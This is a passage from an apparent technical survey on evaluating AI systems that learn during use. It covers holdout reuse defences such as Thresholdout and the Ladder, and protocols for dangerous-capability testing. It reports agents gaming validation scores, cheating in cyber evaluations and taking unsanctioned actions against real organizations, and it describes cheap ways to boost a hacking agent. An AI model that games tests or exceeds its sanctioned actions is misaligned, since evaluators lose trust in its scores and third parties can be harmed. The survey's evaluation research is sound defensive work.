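This criticism applies to some existing benchmarks more than others. Old answers are of little use in Twenty Questions, where the models' gains came mostly from identifying the word's category earlier. Old answers also cannot solve a new sliding puzzle in EvaLearn, though a method from an earlier puzzle might. In MemoryAgentBench, an agent that retrieved passages by keyword search classified 75.4% of sentences correctly, compared with 82.0% for the same model with the text in its context, so looking up similar cases is enough for most of that score. The link between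 gains and task similarity in Evo-Memory fits either explanation, because similar tasks can share both a reusable method and details worth copying. The criticism applies most to StepLearn's later rounds, because on web tasks its agent can retrieve up to two examples from past successes, and after the first round these may come from the same task.

None of the five teaches concepts separately and then tests new combinations. A different part of MemoryAgentBench comes closest, by asking questions about stored facts, some of which later text has replaced. The best agent answered 78% of questions about a single fact but only 28% of those that required combining several, so good recall of single facts does not guarantee that an agent can use them together. The combined questions can be answered, since the reasoning model o4-mini answered 80% of them when the text was only 6,000 tokens long, but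 it answered only 14% at 32,000 tokens.

### When lower prediction error is not usable memory

Evaluators of systems that update their weights often report *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. When the loss is based on log probabilities, Dawid's total penalty is a valid score for prediction, but it is misleading as evidence that the system will remember what it read.

*Beyond Perplexity* (Song, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with invented access codes. The researchers showed each of three Qwen3 models a sentence containing a code, made one small update to an adapter, removed the sentence and asked for the code. The loss on the correct answer fell by 0.50 to 0.67 for direct questions, but none of the models produced a correct code in 48 attempts, whether the question was direct, reworded or delayed.

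The two results are compatible. If an update doubles the probability of the right word from 1% to 2%, the loss on that word falls by about 0.69, but a model that always picks the most likely word will still choose the wrong one.

A stronger update did produce recall. The smallest model gave the right code for 73% of direct questions and 54% of reworded ones, but its success on checks of unrelated behavior fell from 98% to 10%. The experiment shows that an evaluator needs more than lower loss to establish memory, and more than recall to establish that the memory is useful. It used small models and simple updates, so it does not show that better methods of updating weights must fail.

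Song and colleagues also reviewed 24 papers and sorted their evidence into three levels. The lowest is better performance on the current text, subject or task. The middle level is evidence that the model has stored or compressed information in its own state. The highest is later behavior, such as applying a user's correction after the original conversation is gone. Most of the evidence did not reach the highest level. Song and colleagues object when others cite better text prediction as evidence of lasting memory, but they do not fault papers that claim only better prediction.

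The five learning benchmarks avoid the basic form of this criticism because they score answers or completed tasks instead of loss, but they do not address all of it. Their main results do not show whether learning one kind of task harms unrelated abilities, which matters most for systems that change their weights. MemoryAgentBench does test whether an agent uses new facts in place of old ones, which a score on a steady stream of tasks could miss.

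Song and colleagues propose two further controls. The first is to reset the system before each new piece of information, as in the experiment described earlier. The second is to compare it with a system that gets the same information in an ordinary external store, is asked the same questions and has a disclosed budget. In their test of corrected codes, the one-step update never produced the old or the new code in 72 cases, while a system using a store that replaced old entries gave only the corrected code in 68. But a keyword search that found the right entry every time in an easy test never ranked it first when the store also contained reworded decoys. Updating weights may still be worthwhile where privacy, speed or limited context rules out a store, but the evaluator then has to measure that advantage as well as the learning.

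## Reusing held-out questions without giving them away

Most of the experiments described so far need items that the system has not seen before, and good items are expensive to write. Evaluators therefore reserve a *holdout*, a set of items kept out of development, and score successive versions of a system on it. The first score is a fair estimate of performance on new items. Later scores can be too high if developers use earlier ones to decide what to test next, which is called *adaptive reuse*.

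Developers can overfit to held-out questions even if nobody leaks them, because they keep the changes that raise the holdout score. Some of those changes would help on any questions of the same kind, but others happen to suit these particular ones, and over many rounds the lucky changes accumulate.

### A secret answer key and 400 random answer sheets

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a secret answer key. A contestant fills in 400 answer sheets by tossing coins, and the organizers report each sheet's score. The scores cluster around 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The contestant keeps every sheet that scores above 50% and flips every answer on the others, which turns a score of 49% into 51%. The 400 sheets now average about 51.3%.

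For each question, the contestant then takes the majority answer across the sheets. On average, about 205 of the 400 votes are right, with a standard deviation of 10. More than 200 are right about 69% of the time, so the combined sheet scores about 69%. But the contestant has learned nothing about the subject. If each sheet had also included coin-toss answers to 1,000 questions that the organizers never scored, the same majority vote would get about 50% of those right.

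Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, call this kind of procedure a boosting attack. Their version discards the low-scoring sheets instead of flipping them and would score about 64% here. Submitting only the best of the 400 sheets would score about 55%. Most of the inflation therefore comes from combining many weak hints rather than picking the best sheet.

The contestant filled in all 400 sheets before seeing any score, and only the final sheet depended on the results, so a single round of adaptation is enough. A developer with no bad intentions does much the same thing by trying 400 small changes separately and then combining the ones that helped. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) describes a similar example as a mistake that an honest but careless scientist could make.

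### How quickly the error grows

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) summarizes the worst-case results for a holdout of n items and k queries, where a query is a request for one score. The formulas omit constants and some logarithmic factors. The last two columns show the effect of increasing the number of queries from 400 to 6,400.

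| How the evaluator answers | Largest error grows like | Error on the same test | Test size for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, queries fixed in advance | √(log k / n) | 1.2 times as large | 1.5 times as large |
| Exact scores, adaptive queries | √(k / n) | 4 times as large | 16 times as large |
| Scores with added noise, adaptive queries | k^(1/4) / √n | 2 times as large | 4 times as large |

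The majority-vote example follows the second row. The combined score is about 55% with 25 sheets, 60% with 100, and 69% with 400, so quadrupling the number of sheets roughly doubles the inflation.

Noise helps because the attack depends on tiny differences between scores. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) borrows the method from differential privacy, which adds enough randomness that changing any one record barely changes the probability of any published result. A developer who sees only such results cannot tune a system to individual test items. The paper also describes a more elaborate method that could answer far more queries but requires an impractical amount of computation. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive queries for a test of n items, or about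 a million for a 1,000-item test.

### Thresholdout line by line

Adding noise to every score wastes protection on queries that do not need it. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues introduced Thresholdout, an algorithm that answers from the holdout only when a result looks overfitted. It compares each score on a training set, which the developer can see in full, with the score on the hidden holdout. The evaluator chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B.

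1. Before the first query, draw a random number from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak at zero) with scale 2σ. Add it to T to get the working threshold.
2. When a query arrives, check the budget. If B is below 1, refuse to answer.
3. Otherwise, compute the average score on the training set and on the holdout, and draw new noise with scale 4σ.
4. If the gap between the two scores is no larger than the working threshold plus this noise, report the training score. The budget does not change.
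5. If the gap is larger, report the holdout score plus noise with scale σ. Reduce B by 1 and draw a new working threshold as in step 1.

Suppose T is 4 points and the noise is small. If a system scores 71% on the training set and 70% on the holdout, the developer gets the answer "71%" and learns only that the two scores are close. If it scores 80% and 70%, the developer gets an answer near 70% and uses up one unit of the budget. The budget therefore limits how many times the developer can overfit and be corrected, but it barely limits queries that pass the check.

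Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on made-up data. They gave each of 20,000 records 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin toss, then used half the records for training and half as the holdout. An analyst kept measurements that correlated with the label in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored above 63% on the ordinary holdout, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. With Thresholdout, the same procedure did not overfit to the holdout. The procedure still found a good classifier on a second dataset, in which 20 measurements predicted the label.

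The experiment used less noise than the proof requires. The proof's formula also requires about 17 million holdout items to answer 1,000 queries to within 10 points with 95% confidence and a budget of 10. An evaluator with 1,000 items can use Thresholdout as a sensible precaution, but without a useful guarantee.

In an AI evaluation, a public practice set can serve as the training set. The proof also holds for any other source of candidate scores, so a developer could submit a predicted score and learn only whether it was close.

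### Reporting only records, or only pass and fail

A leaderboard needs an accurate score for the best submission so far, but accuracy matters much less for the rest. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm therefore reports a new score, rounded, only if the submission beats the previous best by a set step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a step of 1 point and a current best of 70%, submissions that score 70.6% and 52% both get the answer "70%".

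This defeats the majority-vote attack because few random sheets set a record. Among 400 of them, only six or seven would beat every earlier sheet even if the step were zero, so the contestant gets a handful of hints instead of 400. The Ladder's worst-case error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But it also shrinks more slowly as the test gets longer, so halving it takes about eight times as many items instead of the usual four times.

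Choosing the step in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. This version compares the new submission with the best one item by item and reports an improvement only if it exceeds one standard error of the difference. They used it to rerun a competition from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The ranking was very close to the original, and the few changes near the top were small enough to be due to chance.

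The Generic Holdout of Nakkiran and Błasiok reveals even less. The developer proposes a claim and a test of it, and the evaluator says only whether the claim passed. If the developer tests at most s claims and stops after k have passed, the chance of accepting any false claim is at most

s^k × p

where p is the chance that a single false claim passes. Suppose the claim is that a version's true accuracy exceeds 60%, and the test has 1,000 items. For a single version, a pass mark of about 62.5% keeps the chance of a false pass at 5%. If the developer may try 100 versions and stops at the first pass, p has to fall to 0.0005, which raises the pass mark to about 65%. Stopping at the second pass instead requires about 67%. The number of attempts matters much less than the number of successes.

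The same bound holds if the developer stops after k failures. This rule suits routine checks that each update still works, where the developer expects most claims to pass. In both cases the evaluator needs a separate set of items to estimate the accuracy of a version that passed, because a pass does not show by how much it passed.

### Why popular benchmarks overfitted less than they could have

In 2015, Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of overfitting to reused test data. More systematic studies around 2019 found much less overfitting.

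*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet set. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If years of tuning to the old test had caused the drop, recent models should have lost their advantage. The researchers who built the new sets attribute the drop to slightly harder images.

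Kaggle provides a cleaner comparison because it usually splits each test at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition, but their private scores decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It found little or no overfitting overall, and the top submissions' accuracy was typically less than 1 point lower on the private part. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or non-random splits. In one competition, for example, the public and private parts contained brain recordings from different people.

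Researchers have offered several explanations, which probably work together:

- **Attention to records.** Blum and Hardt point out that analysts who check only whether they have clearly beaten the previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves.
- **Similar models.** Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. A thousand similar models give chance far fewer opportunities than a thousand unrelated ones.
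- **Many possible answers.** Feldman and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of queries needed for a given inflation grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. Their best attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories and 50,000 test images, inflated accuracy by about 3 points with 5,000 queries. The keep-or-flip attack would gain about 10 points with that many queries on 50,000 yes-or-no questions.
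- **Short recipes.** Successful methods tend to consist of a few standard choices, which leave little room for the quirks of one test set. This idea goes back to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021).

None of these applies to every holdout. If a test has 300 yes-or-no items and the developer studies every score, the test is much less protected than ImageNet was.

### Automated research agents

Agents now repeatedly change and score systems, and can do so far more often than people. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used such agents to test the explanation about short recipes. A Claude-based agent developed models on eight datasets, using validation scores as a guide. Another agent then summarized the winning strategy in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent given only that prompt and the training data largely reproduced the performance.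 For one language model with about 30 non-default settings, even 16 tokens were enough, but 8 were not.

They also tried giving the first agent only one bit of feedback after each attempt, indicating whether the new model was the best so far. The agent did at least as well as it had with full scores. One-bit feedback also has a guarantee that is practical for tests of ordinary size. With 5,000 test items, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, we can be 95% confident that every model reported as the best so far has a true accuracy close to its measured accuracy. The margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first such model and 4.7 for the seventh. With 1,000 items, these margins grow to 5.3 and 10.5 points.

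The results were much worse when the agents could see the validation data and were told to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never used. This advantage disappeared when a fresh agent received only a short description of the strategy. Checking for this drop identified every checkpoint that had exploited the data and wrongly flagged 9% of those that had not, so an evaluator can use this check to audit a suspicious result.

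*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that frontier language models exploited the particular tests used to select their programs even when nobody told them to cheat or framed the task as an attack.

*AIRA_2* (2026) estimates how much agents lose by relying on validation scores. On MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle competitions for agents, choosing each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 points. The paper attributes this gap to agents gaming the scores they report themselves and to using one validation set both to guide the search and to pick the winner. The gap probably overstates the overfitting, because choosing by test score also favors submissions that were lucky on the test. Overfitting seems milder in ordinary tuning. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overtuning in about 60% of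 runs that searched for good model settings.

### Detailed feedback weakens the protection

Many AI leaderboards publish a score for each task so that users can weight the tasks as they like. A submission can then set a record under one weighting but not another, which gives developers many more chances to learn about the test. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that the test size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the size needed to answer every adaptive query accurately.

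They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule for sending each prompt to one of two good models, and the attacker combined the promising rules by majority vote. In one condition, the leaderboard showed a submission's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, it showed a submission's task scores unless a single earlier submission had done at least as well on every task. A *false winner* came first on the reused half of the data but not on the held-out half.

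| Benchmark | False winners, overall records only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM | 61% | 100% |

The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others. Few human teams would submit that many, but an automated search easily could. Allouah and Duchi do not know how often this weakness affects ordinary development, but their results mean that the good record of single-score leaderboards is weak evidence about leaderboards that publish a score for every task.

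### When the system can read the questions

All of these methods limit what a developer learns from scores. A test-time learner also reads the questions, and it can store them with its own answers even if the evaluator never releases a score. Even if Thresholdout added noise to every result, the system would still have those stored questions and answers.

The Kaggle evidence has the same gap. Contestants receive the private test questions without the answers, and Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that someone could overfit to those questions without seeing any scores. They assumed this was rare, but majority-vote training, described earlier, routinely learns from test questions in this way.

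A more general result covers both scores and notes. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, showed that a learner can do better on the data it learned from than on new data only to the extent that it retains information about that data. Suppose a system learns from n items, and the evaluator then takes a snapshot and scores it on the same items and on new ones. For scores between 0 and 1, the expected difference satisfies

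inflation ≤ √(I / 2n)

where I is the *mutual information* between the items and the system's state, which measures how much the state reveals about which items the system met. The formula uses natural units (nats), and one bit is 0.693 nats. The table gives the limit for 1,000 items.

| Information about the items in the state | Largest expected inflation |
|---|---|
| None | 0 points |
| 1 bit | 2 points |
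| 10 bits | 6 points |
| 100 bits | 19 points |
| 1,000 bits | 59 points |

The bound is useful when the test can influence only a small choice. If a developer uses the test to pick one of 1,024 prompts and nothing else carries over, the choice contains at most 10 bits of information, so the expected inflation is at most 6 points.

This bound is almost useless for notes. A page of 3,000 characters is 24,000 bits as plain text. Even if compression reduced this to one bit per character, the limit would be 102 points, which rules out nothing on a 100-point scale. Bertran and colleagues derive a similar bound from the number of tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, their bound for a 32-token note still allows scores to be inflated by up to 44 points on a 1,000-item test, at 95% confidence.

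Notes may inflate a score by far less than their length allows. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a system that stored 100 answers and guessed the rest would gain 5 points, although the upper limit for 100 bits is 19. Notes can also be long but contain little about particular items. GPT-4o's program for the Game of 24 would be much the same whichever puzzles it had practiced on. But an evaluator usually can't measure how much the notes reveal about the items, and their length gives only an upper limit.

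We can also use the formula to calculate the minimum information an agent's state must hold about the items to produce a given gain. In the worked example with 200 items per set, the agent scored 17 points higher on the old items than on new ones. If that was its average gain over many runs, its state must have held at least 17 bits about the items. A notebook can hold far more than that, so the notebook's size would not have predicted the gain.

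The bound applies to the average over possible sets of items and learning runs, so a single run can exceed it. It also assumes the items are drawn independently from one population. If a system keeps notes, the evaluator can reliably prevent inflated scores only by deleting everything the system saved from the test or by using new items.

### Rules for scores, retired items and the final set

1. Draw every set from one pool at the start. Divide the items at random into a practice set, a working holdout and several sealed reserves. Test-makers who write alternate forms later have to match their difficulty, and the new ImageNet test shows how hard that is even for people who follow the original procedure closely.

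2. Release no more than the decision requires.

| Purpose | What to release | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what to improve | Full results on the practice set | No limit |
| Check that practice scores hold up | Thresholdout answers | When the budget runs out |
| Track the best version | New records only, by a set step | After a set number of records |
| Approve or reject a version | Pass or fail | After a set number of passes |
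| Publish a result | One exact score on the final set | After one use |

3. Count every scored run, including runs by copies. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. Fifty copies of an agent that share what they learn should therefore have one account and one budget between them.

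4. Keep the scoring out of the agent's hands. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a first study in which failure reports contained the expected answers. For the second study, the researchers removed the answers from the reports, froze a split of 151 recordings for development and 107 for testing, and scored the final solutions themselves.

5. Reset the system before every item on the working holdout. If the purpose is to measure learning and the system has to keep its state, treat the items as used up for that system, for any copy that shares its memory, and for any later model that trains on the logs.

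6. Demote old items instead of throwing them away. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets and turning the old one into a validation set after each round. Retired items can join the practice set, and a sealed reserve becomes the new working holdout.

7. Check for inflation before it becomes obvious. Score one frozen snapshot on the working holdout and on a reserve, resetting it before each item, and do not show the developer either result. With 1,000 items in each set, the difference has a standard error of about 2 points, so this check will catch an inflation of 6 points but can easily miss one of 2.

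8. Use the final set once, after the developer has committed to a version. About 1,100 items give a 95% interval of 3 points in either direction. If the developer goes back to work because of the result, the final set has become a working holdout, and the next published score needs a reserve that nobody has opened.

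## Designing dangerous-capability tests for systems that learn

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a system could help someone cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Developers use the result to decide whether to release the system and which safeguards it needs. If the system can learn, its starting ability is a poor guide, because an attacker can train it before using it. The evaluator should estimate its *reachable capability*, the best performance it could attain with the experience that users or attackers could realistically give it. This can be higher than any value of a(k), because an attacker can choose the system's experiences, while a(k) averages over those it might happen to have.

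Developers can leave hazardous data out of the training of protein models so that the models never learn dangerous biology. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that this filtering was effective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning, which is further training by someone who has the weights. A test of the model as released could therefore find little danger even if an attacker could train the ability back in.

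### How a 50% threshold can give two answers

Suppose a developer will release an agent without extra safeguards only if it solves fewer than 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The agent in the earlier worked example scored 40% with a reset before every item and 58% on new items after learning, when it also had more attempts. The developer would release it without extra safeguards based on the first score but not the second.

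A retest on the same tasks can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose another agent solves 40% of tasks at first. After practice, it solves 70% of the tasks it practiced on but only 42% of new ones. Most of the gain on practiced tasks comes from remembering answers, which are useless against a real target. A developer who relied on the 70% would hold back an agent that had hardly become more dangerous.

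Some knowledge of a particular target should count as part of an agent's dangerous capability. An attacker may spend weeks on one company's network, and what the agent learns early can help it later. The evaluator should let the agent keep notes between attempts at the same target if an attacker could do so, and use new targets to measure how much of what it learned helps elsewhere.

### What $36 of computing can add

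*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent on a small budget and without outside help. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an old, openly available model. Its tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver finds a hidden string by exploiting a weakness. Hacking suits this kind of improvement because the attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt worked.

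The agent solved 58% of 36 held-out tasks on a single attempt. The researchers tried five methods of improving that rate and found that an attacker could raise it to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%. This would take 8 hours of computing on one advanced chip and cost less than $36.

| What the attacker does | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Makes more attempts | During the attack | More successes, with diminishing returns |
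| Allows more steps per attempt | During the attack | More successes, though the agent often repeated one command |
| Has the model revise the prompt after each failure | During the attack | The largest gain for the money |
| Trains the model on its own successes | Before the attack | Better results on held-out tasks |
| Has the model redesign the agent's workflow | Before the attack | Better workflows, but uneven progress |

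Much of the headline gain comes from comparing several attempts with one, and even an agent that learned nothing would benefit from retrying. But revising the prompt worked better than plain retries, so the agent did learn something from its failures. The clearest transferable gain came from training the model on 33 successful runs from a separate set of practice tasks, which improved its performance on the held-out tasks. Training for twice as long made the model's answers less varied, so it gained less from extra attempts.

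The target determines which methods an attacker can use. Someone who has copied a program to their own computer can attack it thousands of times, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues call the second kind of target *stateful*, because it retains the effects of earlier attempts. An attacker would practice for such a target elsewhere, perhaps on a copy, and then try the real attack once. Evaluators should report success over many attempts for targets that allow retries, and first-attempt success after practice for those that do not.

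This study used easy tasks from a high-school competition, so its percentages do not predict how much a current model would gain. It shows that an attacker doesn't need much money or a stronger model to raise a model's score well above its result on an ordinary test.

### A protocol for testing reachable capability

1. Write down the threshold, the score to compare with it, and the attacker's assumed resources. These include money, attempts, tools, feedback and access to the model's weights.

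2. Save the starting state and isolate the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge that the institute ran 122 times in 2026, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. An agent that practices hacking for weeks has many more chances to do so.

3. Run a learning phase of stated length, such as 500 tasks or 30 days of simulated use. Base the length on how long the system will keep its memory after release. Pause at intervals and test a snapshot, because ability may peak before the end.

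4. Repeat the learning phase with several histories. Some should resemble ordinary work, including work close to the danger, such as security research. In at least one, a red team (testers who play the attacker) should choose the tasks and feedback that will raise the dangerous ability fastest.

5. Test each snapshot on new tasks with learning off, and raise the number of attempts and the computing budget until the score stops rising or reaches the attacker's assumed limit. Read the records of successful runs as well. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a learner could save a trick that works only in the test.

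6. Report the result for every history, with the average and the highest.

7. Delete the trained states. The learning phase may have taught the agent a dangerous skill that the original lacked.

The table gives invented results for one agent, with 200 new tasks per test.

| Learning history | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Office work | 39% |
| Software development | 42% |
| Network administration | 45% |
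| Security research | 53% |
| Hostile | 61% |

The five learning histories average 48%, so a developer who looked only at the average would release the agent. An attacker would choose the history that leads to 61%. Even if the developer can prevent that kind of training, for example by keeping the weights private and detecting hostile use, the 53% result still matters because it came from honest work.

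The evaluator should retest the highest-scoring snapshot on another set of new tasks, because choosing the best of several results favors lucky ones. If all five snapshots truly had a 45% success rate, at least one would still score above 50% about a third of the time. A score just under the 50% threshold is also weak evidence that the snapshot's true rate is below it. With 200 independent tasks, the score has to be about 44% or lower before the evaluator can be 95% confident of that.

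Critics could object that almost any model becomes dangerous if an expert trains it long enough, so a test with a hostile history measures the red team's skill more than the system's capabilities. Wei and colleagues avoided this by giving the agent no outside knowledge. Real attackers have outside knowledge, so the evaluator may want to include some. The red team should then give the same lessons to an older system that is already available. If the older system performs just as well, the new one adds little to the danger.

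Deletion has to cover notes, adapters, caches and backups. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that merely possessing a powerful model creates a risk, because someone could steal it. The same applies to a snapshot that has learned to hack. Evaluators should also keep the logs out of later training data. Gong, Bi and colleagues warn in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) that removing the original source of an unsafe tendency may not remove its effects from systems derived from that source. To make the test repeatable, evaluators can keep the starting snapshot and the list of learning tasks under restricted access.

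### Evaluating trajectories instead of snapshots

A test before release can cover only a few of the histories that users will create. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose evaluating a system's *trajectory*, the path its abilities and tendencies follow as it learns, both before and after release. One goal, *landscape characterization*, is to map the abilities and tendencies a system can develop and how likely each is. The other, *trajectory forecasting*, is to predict how a particular copy will change, given its current state and its upcoming tasks.

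The map matters most for dangers that arise from ordinary use. For example, a coding assistant could become skilled at writing exploits by working for a security researcher. Forecasts matter most against deliberate attackers, who might use a series of harmless-looking chemistry lessons to change what a system will do.

To draw the map, evaluators would build *trajectory elicitation sandboxes*, controlled environments in which many copies of a system work through long series of sessions in parallel. They could write the tasks in advance, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. Feedback could come from fixed rules, simulated people, or the system's own reflections. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch learning off, test the system in its current state, and then let it continue learning.

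The sandbox results would then be used to train *predictive monitors*. Each training example would combine a system's state, the interactions that came next and the test results afterward. A monitor might estimate that an agent with certain notes has a 20% chance of crossing a danger threshold during its next 100 tasks. Its probabilities should be calibrated, and it should warn when a copy is becoming harder to predict or when an attacker seems to be steering the copy. Long forecasts are especially difficult because the system's answers affect what users ask next.

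### Sensitivity to small differences

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles, both from the mathematics of systems that change over time. One is *chaos*, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example. Meteorologists know the governing equations well, but small errors in measuring today's weather ruin a forecast for next month.

Suppose two copies of an agent differ in ability by 0.1 percentage points, and the gap doubles every 10 tasks. The gap will reach 10 points after about 66 tasks. Measuring the starting states ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 33 tasks. So even with excellent data, a monitor that works well for an agent's first day could be useless over its first month.

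Nobody has shown that deployed AI systems are chaotic in this sense. The paper calls it plausible because the operations that update contexts, notes and weights are complex and nonlinear. Results in the driving experiments described earlier depended heavily on which practice episodes the agent had learned from, but that isn't evidence of chaos, since the sets contained different episodes. A better test would start many copies from one snapshot and many more from the same snapshot with one word changed in its notes. If copies from different groups diverge more than copies within the same group, the changed word probably caused the extra divergence.

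### Several stable end states

The other obstacle is that a system may have several *attractors*, states that it tends to settle into and stay in. Its starting point can affect which one it reaches. For example, an agent might look up an old note, act on it, and save a new note that makes the same approach more likely next time. Two agents with different early notes could settle into different habits and levels of skill.

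If every sandbox run ends in a harmless state, the system may be harmless, or the evaluator may have missed the histories that end in a dangerous one. Suppose 1 in 20 ordinary histories ends in a dangerous state. An evaluator who does five runs has a 77% chance of seeing no dangerous state, and would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even 59 harmless runs would be weak evidence of safety against an attacker, who can deliberately search for a dangerous history.

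A system can have either problem without the other. One example can prove that either problem exists, but ruling one out requires knowing every state the system could reach. Randomness does not reliably help. It may push a system out of a weak habit, but users who reward the habit can strengthen it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to design systems that are easier to evaluate. They suggest four approaches:

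- Use *contractive* update rules, which make small differences shrink instead of grow.
- Choose the system's internal goals with both obstacles in mind. Rewarding curiosity makes a system explore more states but also makes it more sensitive, while rewarding predictability stabilizes it but may trap it in a bad state.
- Stop a system from accumulating more experience than the monitor can forecast.
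- Pause or reverse learning when the monitor loses track of where the system is heading.

The last two look most practical for dangerous capabilities, at least for agents that learn through notes. A developer can limit the notes or restore an earlier copy without inventing a new learning method. But the paper acknowledges that all four are voluntary, and it leaves regulation to later work.

### Objections to the proposal and what researchers have tried

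Pacchiardi and colleagues reply to five objections. The most serious is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. They answer that this may be true, but that only experiments like the ones they propose could settle it. That is a fair reason to start the research, but not yet to rely on forecasts in a release decision.

Another objection is that developers already explore possible behavior through fine-tuning and red-teaming. One reply is that current practice has the same aim but doesn't use information about what a deployed system will experience. This reply is stronger for monitoring after release than for testing before it, because a red team that fine-tunes a model already estimates part of the model's reachable capability.

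Some critics think existing monitoring tools, such as filters on a system's output, are enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that filters can catch clearly harmful answers, but expect them to miss some new abilities or detect others too late. Other critics would test the system after every update, as researchers do with programs that learn a sequence of narrow tasks. That becomes impossible when a general-purpose system learns separately for each of millions of users. A third objection is that users can already build new kinds of agents around a model, so nobody can test everything before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this compatible with their proposal, because such agents often learn too.

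Researchers have tried only parts of the plan. One team built a simple predictive monitor, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behavior will change as evidence accumulates in its context. Several benchmarks test learning from context or stored notes in narrow fields. *Is One Score Enough?*, described earlier, tests an agent at successive stages of its memory, much as a sandbox would. Combining broad sandboxes with monitors trained on their results is still a proposal.

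### Attempts and budgets in current tests

Published evaluations have allowed several attempts per task. According to a comparison by Wei and colleagues, the UK and US government institutes gave OpenAI's o1 model 10 attempts per cyber task in 2024. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30, and OpenAI calculated success within 12 attempts for o3 and o4-mini. In these tests, the evaluators did not revise the prompt after failures, train the model on its successes or improve its workflow, so they measured what an attacker gains by retrying but not what the system could learn between attempts.

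A report can also give either the average success rate across attempts or the number of challenges solved at least once. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports an average success rate of 59% on one set of attack scenarios, and 20 of 22 challenges solved at least once on another. The second measure is closer to what an attacker could do against a target that allows many tries.

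Evaluators now pay more attention to the computing budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of its short cyber tasks were solved only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. At an 80% success rate, current leading models could complete tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. If the score is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats it as a lower bound on the model's ability. METR (2026) considers a raw score adequate when extra spending hardly changes it, but wants a measure that accounts for spending when the returns are high.

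A small compute budget is particularly misleading when testing systems that learn, because it cuts off the longest tasks first, and those give an agent the most time to learn from its mistakes. AISI found that extra compute helped most when agents could check their work, as they can in coding and hacking. On HealthBench, where feedback is weaker, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

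A company's threshold can refer to what a model is able to do rather than to its average score. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said the model's preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out this level, and it increased its testing of safeguards. Ruling out this level for a system that learns would require evidence about what the system could do after learning as well as on its first day.

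### The Zero Energy cyber range

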